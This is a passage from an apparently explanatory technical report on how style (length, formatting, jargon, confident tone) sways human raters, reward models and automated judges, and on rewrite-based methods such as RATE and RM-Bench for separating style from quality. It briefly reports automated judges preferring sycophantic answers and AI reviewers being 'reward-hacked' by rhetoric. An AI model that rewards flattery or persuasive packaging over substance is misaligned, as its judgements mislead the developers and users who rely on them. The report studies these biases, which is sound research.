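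This fits the disagreement over lists in Community Alignment. When only one answer uses lists, some voters will choose it for its layout and others will choose the plain one for the same reason, which pulls the result towards an even split. When both answers have the same layout, more voters may decide on something else, such as which answer is right. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because related models resemble each other in many ways, and Bakshi and colleagues can't separate the effect of similar answers from the effect of differences between voters.

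The multiplier makes style coefficients from closely related models hard to compare with those from unrelated models. Suppose a layout adds 0.20 to the log-odds of winning between unrelated models. If the multiplier applies to every part of an answer's appeal, the same layout would add 0.27 between two versions of one model, without anyone liking it more. But the multiplier is too small to explain the difference between Arena and Community Alignment. Formatting adds about 0.4 to the log-odds in Arena and 1.0 in Community Alignment, a ratio of well over two.

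The evidence is inconclusive on whether the multiplier is higher still for two samples from a single model, as might be expected given their greater similarity. Bakshi and colleagues examined 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, some of which were between two summaries from the same model, and estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for those pairs. In separate analyses of the two halves of the dataset, the estimates fell to 1.02 and 1.08, and neither was clearly different from 1. More similar summaries also received less decisive votes, the opposite of the pattern in Arena.

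To learn whether users prefer a new tuning to the old one, a developer should therefore ask them to compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes they used, because ordinary scores place closely related models too near each other. With Llama 4 Maverick, for example, direct votes would measure the gap between the two versions better than their ranks do, but the votes alone would not show how much of the preference was for tone and how much for content.

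## Experiments that change style and keep content fixed

Two responses from the same model can still differ in quality. A researcher can remove that difference too by taking one response, changing its style, and asking people or automated judges to choose between the two versions. The altered version is a *content-preserving rewrite* if it keeps the original's claims, reasoning and errors. For example, if the original wrongly says that savings double in 20 years, the rewrite must say the same.

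If the rewrites are perfect, both versions contain the same claims, so neither capability nor quality can explain the result. Rewriting also solves the overlap problem, because a researcher can strip headings from a strong model's answers and add them to a weak model's.

It is hard to rewrite a text so that only its style changes, but a few changes of style need no rewriting. A program can delete bold markers and leave every word in place. In *TitleTrap*, Du paired AI-generated abstracts with three kinds of title (a brand name and a colon, a plain description, and a question) and found that the title alone could change the scores GPT-4o and Claude gave. But turning a list into prose, or making a hesitant answer sound confident, requires new sentences, which researchers usually have a language model write.

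The capability of the model that rewrites the answers can become a confounder. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a stronger model rewrites all its answers with headings, correcting one in five of the wrong ones. Voters who care only about correctness compare each answer with its rewrite. In 10% of pairs only the rewrite is right, and in the rest they choose at random. The rewrites win 55% of the comparisons, and a researcher who assumed that the content was unchanged would attribute the extra wins to the headings.

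A rewriter may also add an example, drop a caveat or tidy the spelling. Even if the new version keeps every claim, it picks up the rewriter's habits, so comparing it with the original measures the effect of those habits as well as the change the researcher wanted.

### Flawed answers and confident ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some contained invented names or bad advice, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. A group of 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of answers in both orders, and 20 experts judged 200 of them.

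The table gives Elo ratings for five of the twelve kinds of answer. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
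| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating among the crowd workers by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Their ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one, compared with 31% for the experts' ratings. The errors were not subtle. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

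Many crowd workers may not have paid attention. Their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random clicking pulls all the ratings towards the same value, which would explain why the crowd's ratings are so close together. It would not explain why the crowd penalised shortness more than major errors, since random clicking shrinks both penalties.

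However, the content also varied. GPT-4 wrote each answer separately, and Wu and Aji hand-edited any that did not meet the requirements. For the stress question, the correct answer recommended a support network, while the one with spelling mistakes recommended deep breaths and a hobby. A 50-word answer also has room for less advice than a 100-word one, so the penalty for shortness could reflect a reasonable preference for more help. The experiment is better evidence that the crowd workers cared little about accuracy than that they cared a lot about style.

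Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone by instructing five models to be authoritative or cautious, or to use complex language or words suitable for a child. The raters could not see these instructions. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers scored the outputs' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

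Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. But the instructions changed content as well as tone. Models instructed to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an instruction, and their remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. People may therefore have given cautious outputs low scores because of the missing content.

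The results on factual errors are more informative, because Hosking and colleagues measured the change in content. They carefully checked 300 outputs for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowd's, leaving out refusals. Crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, but they missed more when the output was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs written without an instruction, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers could see the tone too, so their judgements are an imperfect standard, but they had at least checked the claims.

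Crowd workers' ratings of correctness are a poor tool for separating style from quality. If a confident tone makes an answer seem correct, perceived correctness mediates the effect of tone on preference. Raters' general impressions also influence these ratings. Hosking and colleagues showed raters outputs that belonged to a different prompt. The raters rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the request.

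### Rewriting a rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel out the rewriter's habits. They designed it for reward models, but it works for anything that scores or compares texts. The naive way to measure the effect of length on the reward $R$ is to subtract the average reward of short answers from that of long ones. If the long answers are also better, the difference includes the reward for their quality.

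A single rewrite avoids this by comparing each answer with a version of itself. Let $S$ be the instruction to shorten a text and $L$ the instruction to lengthen it. For a long answer $y$, the effect of length is

$$R(y) - R(S(y)),$$

and for a short answer it is $R(L(y)) - R(y)$. The trouble is that a person wrote one of the two texts and a language model the other.

RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite. It shortens a long answer, lengthens the result, and compares the two rewritten versions:

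$$R(L(S(y))) - R(S(y)).$$

For a short answer, it uses $R(L(y)) - R(S(L(y)))$. The original drops out of the comparison, and the rewriter has written both texts.

Eight examples that Reber and colleagues chose at random show the difference this makes. The originals are human-written answers to questions in the ELI5 dataset. GPT-4o rewrote them, and a public reward model, ArmoRM, scored every version. The table averages the published rewards.

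| Original answers | Reward for the original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (lengthened) | 0.134 (shortened again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shortened) | 0.114 (lengthened again) |

The naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.123 − 0.109 = 0.014. The single rewrite gives 0.029 for the short answers and 0.009 for the long ones, an average of 0.019. The double rewrite gives 0.004 and zero, an average of 0.002. Lengthening the short answers raised their reward by 0.029, but shortening them again lowered it by only 0.004, so most of the gain must have come from something else GPT-4o did. For instance, one original began "Pros for ssd's". GPT-4o corrected this to "SSDs" and laid the text out neatly, and those improvements remained when the text was shortened again.

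Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but Reber and colleagues also found large differences between single and double rewrites across the whole dataset. The naive method gave misleading results for other reward models too, overstating the length bias of one called FsfairX. The developers of a second model tried to remove FsfairX's biases. The double rewrite indicated that they had removed the length bias but had also made their model penalise complex writing.

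### Why the second rewrite works, and when it doesn't

Reber and colleagues split the reward into two parts that add up:

$$R = g(w, z) + h(m).$$

Here $w$ is the feature under study, such as length, and $z$ is everything that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The rewriter's mark, $m$, covers the things it tends to change without being asked, such as spelling and punctuation. The original has its own value, $m_0$, and the two rewrites have $m_1$ and $m_2$. For a long original, the single rewrite measures

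$$g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(m_0) - h(m_1),$$

while the double rewrite measures

$$g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(m_2) - h(m_1).$$

If the rewriter leaves the same kind of mark each time, $h(m_2)$ and $h(m_1)$ are equal on average and cancel. With a single rewrite, $h(m_0)$ and $h(m_1)$ don't cancel, because people and language models spell systematically differently.

Comparing the two rewrites requires two assumptions. The mark the rewriter leaves on a text must change the reward by the same amount whether the text is long or short, so that the effects of the mark and of length simply add. The rewriter must also leave the same kind of mark regardless of the text it receives and the direction of the change. If the first rewrite corrects an error, the comparison is not necessarily biased, because the second rewrite can inherit the correction. But the estimate then describes the effect of style on a corrected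 answer.

Changes that come and go with the instruction do cause bias. If a rewriter adds facts when it lengthens a text and drops them when it shortens it, the value of those facts will look like an effect of length. One published example about tone has the same problem. The original lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. When told to make the text negative, GPT-4o wrote "unable to", which reversed the claim. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The second rewrite cannot separate the effect of tone from that of content, because both changed together each time.

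The two rewrites may also differ less than the researcher intended. After GPT-4o lengthened the list about SSDs and then shortened it, the list still explained why a small drive is useful, which the original had not. In that case the researcher is comparing a long answer with a medium one and may underestimate the effect of going from short to long.

When the rewriter leaves the content unchanged, the method can work even with no overlap in the data. Reber and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's positivity score as the reward. An accurate classifier should give a review the same score whatever its length. They built a series of datasets in which length was increasingly correlated with positivity, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew with the correlation, but the double-rewrite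 estimate stayed close to zero because rewriting supplied the missing short positive and long negative reviews.

The method is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews, but someone still has to read the rewrites. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. When Reber and colleagues asked it to change the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes to "the same size", its rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

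### What people and reward models choose

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to compare people's choices with those of reward models and automated judges. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it. The last two versions formed the pair.

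For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because these required knowledge of research on language processing. People's choices often differed from those of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

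- People preferred the lengthened version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models did so in 60.1%.
- The version with jargon won 20.9% of the pairs among people and 47.5% among the reward models.
- People chose the more structured version about as often as the models, which did so in 89.5% of pairs.
- People were evenly split over sycophancy, but automated judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

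Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Structure caused the least disagreement for the reward models, at about 15%, while jargon and vagueness each caused more than 50%. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the reward models and people judged the same pairs, so the disagreement reflects a difference in their standards rather than in the capability of the models that wrote the answers.

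Some of the disagreement is noise in the human judgements, though. The published agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same version in only about one in six of the length pairs. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted average human preferences would often disagree with a two-to-one majority.

It is less clear that style alone caused the human preferences. The length instruction asked GPT-4o to change nothing else, but in the published example the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the long one also mentions 30 minutes of daily activity and lower cortisol. The vagueness instruction asked for more topics and less detail on each, which changes the content. The jargon instruction asked for text suited to a technically proficient audience, and its opposite asked for text a non-expert could easily understand, which crowd workers had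 good reason to choose. For structure, the published instruction for the second rewrite is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, since people would be unlikely to have such a strong preference between two equally structured answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases out of the reward models. For each feature, they took pairs from the original training data in which neither response had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes along with ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, made the reward models choose responses with the feature less often. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

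| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only vagueness and jargon showed a clear drop. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

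The results for structure show the risk of this kind of training. In every new pair, the response with the feature was also the one people had already rejected, so the training data artificially linked the feature to losing. This is the reverse of the link that arises when strong models use more formatting. It helped with jargon, which people disliked. But people liked structure, and the reward models had also favored it before the training made them penalize it.

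### Scientific ideas in fifteen versions

Automated judges also choose among research ideas, and the best idea may not have the most impressive description. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each. Nine versions were meant to keep the substance, including the original text, a paraphrase, a verbose version and one full of grand claims. The other six changed the substance, either by removing supporting detail or introducing a logical flaw, with or without added persuasive language, or by adding useful information.

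Deliberately changing the substance as well is a valuable check, because a judge that gives every text the same score shows no style bias but is useless. One judge in the experiment, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to this when it received a fixed set of abstracts as background. Its scores barely changed with style, and it never scored a stronger version above a weaker one.

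Four general-purpose models, averaged over three settings with different background literature, scored the version with more substance higher in 50.4% of pairs. When the stronger version was plain and the weaker one had persuasive packaging, they scored the stronger one higher in 55.4%. Ties count as failures, so guessing would score below 50%. The judges also differed widely. With no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the plain, stronger idea higher 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 1% of the time. Without the Llama model, the average would rise from 55.4% to 70%.

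Ji and colleagues measured style bias as the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a paraphrase. The result was 0.566 points. Because this measure ignores the direction of the difference, it includes random variation in the scores and does not show that judges consistently favoured a particular style. Of the five qualities the judges scored, clarity changed most, by 1.185 points. Restyling can make an idea clearer, so some of that difference is legitimate.

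Still, restyling can affect which ideas receive funding or further work. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the ranking for the plain versions. Restyling changed 4.6% of the places in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30.

Human annotators judged that 95% of the plain rewrites kept the substance of the source, compared with 87.5% of those that combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and promises of practical value. They judged only 82.5% of the combined rewrites equal in quality to the source. A small difference in an automated judge's scores could therefore come from the minority of rewrites that changed the idea. The annotators did not vote on which ideas they preferred, so the experiment measures the style bias of automated judges, not of people.

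Telling the judges to beware of style raised their success against persuasive packaging only from 55.4% to 57.1%. Adding a separate small model that identified each text's style and gave the judge advice based on it raised success to 89.9%. Ji and colleagues trained that model on the same kinds of packaging used in the test, so it may do less well on other kinds.

Even careful rewriting can change the content when the style being changed is confidence. "This method may improve accuracy" and "this method will improve accuracy" are different claims, and the evidence may support only one of them. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* describes a larger experiment with 4,200 rewritten manuscripts and more than 42,000 AI reviews. How a paper presented its evidence and novelty affected the reviews most. Technical register and linguistic complexity, which are easier to change without altering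 a claim, had much smaller or less stable effects.

### Rewrites compared with ordinary votes

Human style preferences are sometimes stronger in rewriting experiments than in ordinary preference data, and sometimes weaker or reversed. The closest comparison comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, people chose it in 65.5% of the ordinary pairs, compared with about 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. When only one had jargon, they chose it in 54.4% of the ordinary pairs, compared with 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations with people's choices were similar in both kinds of data.

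The figure for structure is higher than figures based on individual votes partly because it counts majorities. If each person independently chooses the structured version 80% of the time, a majority of three will choose it in about 90% of pairs. The fair comparison with individual votes is therefore closer to 80% than to 90%, so the figure is not evidence that confounding had hidden a much stronger preference for structure.

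How often raters choose a style also depends on the answer it is compared with. Two versions of one text differ in little except style, whereas two ordinary answers may differ in many other ways. This fits Bakshi and colleagues' finding that Arena votes were more decisive between similar answers. Suppose the random part of the difference in appeal follows a bell curve that is twice as wide for two ordinary answers as for two versions of the same text. If the structured version wins 80% of the rewritten pairs, the same preference for structure would make the structured answer win about 66% of the ordinary pairs, close to the 65.5% in the Skywork data. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that a feature stands out more when a rewrite isolates it.

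This explanation can't explain the result for jargon, because extra noise would pull a preference towards 50% but not past it. Perhaps the ordinary responses with technical terms were also more knowledgeable, or answered questions from people who knew the terms. GPT-4o's rewrites added the terms without adding knowledge. Some of the difference may also come from the data, since Skywork combines several sources, including one designed to counter judges' biases.

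In the LMSYS regression on Arena votes, longer answers tended to win, but people rejected most of the answers that GPT-4o had lengthened. This fits the view that voters like the information in long answers more than the length itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because an answer that a model pads on request may read worse than one that was long to begin with.

An arena could settle some of these questions by changing the style of its answers at random. The regressions by LMSYS, Scale AI and Zilinskas and colleagues all use answers in the models' original style. A site could instead use a short program to remove the bold text and headings from one model's answers in a random half of its contests, without changing a word. Both halves would have the same models and the same kinds of prompts, so a difference in that model's win rate would measure the effect of formatting among ordinary users.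 To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 66%, as in the example of the savings answer, the site would need about 2,100 decisive votes in each half. To test lists against paragraphs, it would need a language model to rewrite the answers, and it would have to put both versions through the rewriter so that the rewriter's own style affected both.

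## Reward models trained on stronger and weaker models' responses

A reward model learns from preference data, in which the effect of a response's style is hard to separate from the capability of the model that wrote it. If strong models wrote most of the preferred responses, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses just because they resemble those models' writing. Developers then pass this error on to the models they train with those scores.

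In training, a reward model gives each response a score $r$. Its loss on a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$ is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher. Training lowers the average loss by using anything in the text that helps predict which response was chosen, including signs of which model wrote it.

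How much it helps a reward model to know which model wrote a response depends on where the labels come from. Suppose again that a strong model is right 80% of the time and a weak one 50%. In 40 of every 100 pairs only the strong model is right, in 10 only the weak one is, and in the other 50 both are right or both are wrong. A developer might always label the strong model's response as better without checking, or careful voters might pick the correct answer and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong. The table shows the lowest average loss that a reward model can reach in each case.

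| What the reward model can detect | Strong model always labelled better | Careful voters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only which answers are correct | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Only which model wrote each answer | Near 0 | 0.65 |

A reward model can fit the developer's labels perfectly by recognising which model wrote each response. Correctness predicts the voters' labels better than authorship does, and once the reward model can check the answers, knowing the author doesn't improve its predictions.

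But checking answers is hard. Recognising which model wrote each response predicts 65% of the careful voters' choices. A reward model that relied on correctness instead, and found the right answer in only 60% of the pairs where exactly one is right, would predict 55% of those choices. It would have to find the right answer in 80% of those pairs to reach 65%.

### Where these pairs come from

Some datasets use several models to get a variety of responses. PRISM draws its first-turn responses from 21 models, and a public dataset based on real users' prompts has responses from 24. People or automated judges choose the winners, so knowing which model wrote a response helps predict its label only to the extent that some models win more often than others.

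In other datasets, developers deliberately pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. They can then label the strong model's response as preferred without using a judge. This label is usually right when only one response is correct. In the example above, the strong model had the correct answer in 40 of the 50 such pairs.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* offers another argument for the practice, which is that a model learns from the difference between the two responses, so even the better one can be weak. Copying a weaker model's answers would be a poor way to improve a stronger model, but comparing two weak answers can still show which direction is better. The paper reports that preference training on such pairs works in state-of-the-art post-training and can make a model better than the responses it learned from. This would be valuable to a developer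 who has no stronger model to learn from.

The model being trained may also learn the stronger model's habits, since preference training readily teaches features such as bold text. Pairing closely related models, such as the 4-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models mentioned earlier, probably reduces the difference in style, but the remaining difference may not be entirely in quality.

A developer can check whether the finished model learned anything useful from the training by giving it tests with known answers. If its mathematics improves, it learned more than layout from the pairs. A reward model's accuracy on further strong-and-weak pairs is much weaker evidence, because recognising which model wrote each response would also raise that accuracy.

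### What reward models learned from PRISM

In July 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues published a study of which pairs reward models have to memorise and which they can predict from others. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on each of 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of the other five. They kept each participant's conversations together so that the reward models could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another in the test.

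Their measure, *counterfactual memorization*, is

$$E[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}] - E[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair not in training}],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. If the average is 0.9 for the reward models that trained on a pair and 0.4 for those that didn't, the pair scores 0.5. Nothing in the other pairs would have led a reward model to expect that choice.

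Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these quantities from the identity of the model that wrote each response, information about the participants, and 84 features of the text. They used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The table shows the average size of the contribution from four groups of features in PRISM.

| Information | Performance on pairs seen in training | Performance on unseen pairs | Memorization |
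|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the person preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The identity of the model that wrote the response made the largest contribution in every column. The reward models also ranked the 21 models that wrote responses in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. When a popular model's response lost to an unpopular one's, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. They seem to have learned a general rule about which models win and then memorised the exceptions.

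Performance also fell on same-model pairs, where no such rule can help, especially on pairs that the reward models had trained on. Author recognition could explain this drop, but a reward model that judged only quality would also do worse on same-model pairs. Two responses from one model are often closer in quality than responses from different models, so they are harder to tell apart. In PRISM, the same-model pairs also come from later turns, after the participant has picked a favourite.

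The contribution of authorship is similarly ambiguous, because none of the 84 features measures whether a response is factually correct. If some models are more accurate and the reward models can partly detect this, the name of the model that wrote a response will act as a proxy for accuracy in the analysis. Verhoeven and colleagues say their results are associations, and that researchers would have to edit the reward models' internal representations to establish a cause.

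Even the ranking of the features depends on the measure. On its own, authorship explained 27% of the variation in performance on seen pairs and 12% on unseen pairs. The strength of the person's preference explained 36% and 30%. (It has a built-in advantage on seen pairs, because the training on PRISM used the strength of each preference.)

The reward models were small, and Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. A reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Larger reward models might check content better and rely less on which model wrote a response.

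In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses, so the reward models could not use authorship as a shortcut. Information about participants was the second-largest contributor to memorization, after strength of preference. The effect came mainly from participants with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The way the researchers collected the data had left another shortcut, which the reward models must have learned from prompts and choices, since they never saw anyone's education.

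An ordinary test on PRISM would not show whether a reward model had learned to recognise particular models' responses, because the same 21 models produced the responses in both the training and test pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend excluding some response models from the training data. If accuracy fell much further on responses from those models than on new prompts, that would be better evidence of the problem.

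### Scores and resemblance to particular models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect in five finished reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They measured how closely a response resembled the writing of each of ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The measure starts with $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that language model $m$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, divided by the response's size in bytes. Plain, common phrasing is probable under every model, so Fein and colleagues subtract the median value for the other nine:

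$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}(s_p).$$

A response gets a high value for a Qwen model if that model assigns it a high probability and the other models assign it a low one. Fein and colleagues calculated these values for 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts and correlated them with the rewards.

The correlations were mostly weak. Their average size was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. For individual language models, some reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The four newer reward models were about as sensitive as a much older one.

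Fein and colleagues interpret this as model style contaminating the rewards, but they didn't hold quality constant. If the responses that resemble a certain model's writing are also more helpful, a good reward model should score them higher. The correlations persisted when they changed the panel of language models and the length adjustment, but those checks don't control for quality either. The result is good evidence that rewards vary with resemblance to particular models, and it puts a rough limit on how much of the overall variation in rewards could be explained by resemblance to any one of these models.

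### Why predictions exaggerate a preference

A reward model can depend too much on style even when no language model wrote the responses. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Users' votes determined which answer in each pair counted as better.

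On new pairs from the same source, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly users' preferences and the reward models' predictions each correlated with answer length. Users tended to prefer the longer answer, but the predictions correlated more strongly with length than the users' preferences did. The same was true of Markdown formatting, though both correlations were weaker.

This can happen when a reward model detects only one feature of a response. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the reward model can detect only length. It will be most accurate if it picks the longer answer every time. The correlation between length and preference is then 0.2 in the users' votes and 1 in the reward model's predictions. Similarly, a reward model that can only recognise which model wrote each response will predict that a model with 65% of the votes wins every contest.

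A reward model should depend less on length as it learns to detect other qualities, and Wang and colleagues found that it did. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same while accuracy on the second slowly rose. Larger models and more training data both reduced the correlation between predictions and style.

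### RM-Bench

Benchmarks for comparing reward models can have the same flaw as the training data. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-BENCH* that many benchmarks take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, which saves money. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both responses for most of their own benchmark. In mathematics and programming, they sampled it repeatedly and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. For general questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into good answers. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the only difference is that the wrong answer says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

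Of the 1,327 prompts, 284 ask for something harmful. For these, GPT-4o wrote only the better response, which is a refusal. A Llama model without safety training wrote the worse one, so authorship can still help a reward model pick the better response.

Each response has three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons for each prompt.

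| Better response | Worse response concise | Worse response detailed | Worse response detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response has a more elaborate style than the worse one in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal ones, and a less elaborate style in Hard ones. These are four of the original results, as percentages of comparisons in which the reward model scored the better response higher.

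| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average but did worse than chance on Hard comparisons. Its Hard scores were 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the worse response was more elaborate.

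The three scores also allow a rough comparison of the effects of style and content. It assumes that the gap in reward between the better and the worse response follows a bell curve, and that a more elaborate style adds a fixed amount to a response's reward. For the Skywork model, a Normal score of 74.7% then corresponds to an average lead of 0.67 standard deviations for the better response. This lead is 0.56 larger on Easy and 0.75 smaller on Hard. A more elaborate style therefore raised the reward about as much as being the better response did.

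Some of this may be a reasonable preference for fuller answers. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions as summaries, and for general questions the concise correct answers average 40 tokens, compared with more than 400 for the detailed wrong ones. A user might get more from a long answer with one error than from a single correct sentence. That defence is weaker in mathematics, where the Skywork model did especially badly, because a detailed solution with the wrong result is not much use.

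Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how well language models perform after being trained with it. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. The comparison used only four reward models, so RM-Bench's advantage is uncertain.

RM-Bench cannot measure author recognition directly, because the same model usually wrote both responses. A reward model that had learned only to recognise strong models would score about 50% on most Normal comparisons. But a low Normal score could equally come from a reward model that had never learned to recognise authors and was bad at finding errors.

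### Higher Hard scores

Later reward models have done better on RM-Bench, though published scores are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues reported a Hard score of 43.3% for FsfairX, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reported 49.8%. In the later tests, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 92.8% on Easy, 79.7% on Normal and 52.4% on Hard. Its Normal score is five points above the original leader's, but style still made a large difference to its accuracy.

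Better training data seem to help more than size. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes a series of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated pairs, as the state of the art for resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. A 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which appears to belong to this series, scored 60.0% on the Hard subset in another 2026 test.

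Other methods try to correct the bias with fewer resources. Shinoda and colleagues tested two corrections for length on FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. The other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how reward changes with length, then subtracts that trend. *Patterning in Practice* instead reweights each training pair and retrains the reward model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
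|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX with locally weighted regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The regression raised the Hard score by 30 points but lowered the Easy score by 29 and the Normal score slightly. The corrected model now rates short answers higher, which helps in Hard comparisons, but it is no better at finding errors. A reward model with no style bias would have three roughly equal scores, and only a higher Normal score would show that it had become better at judging content.

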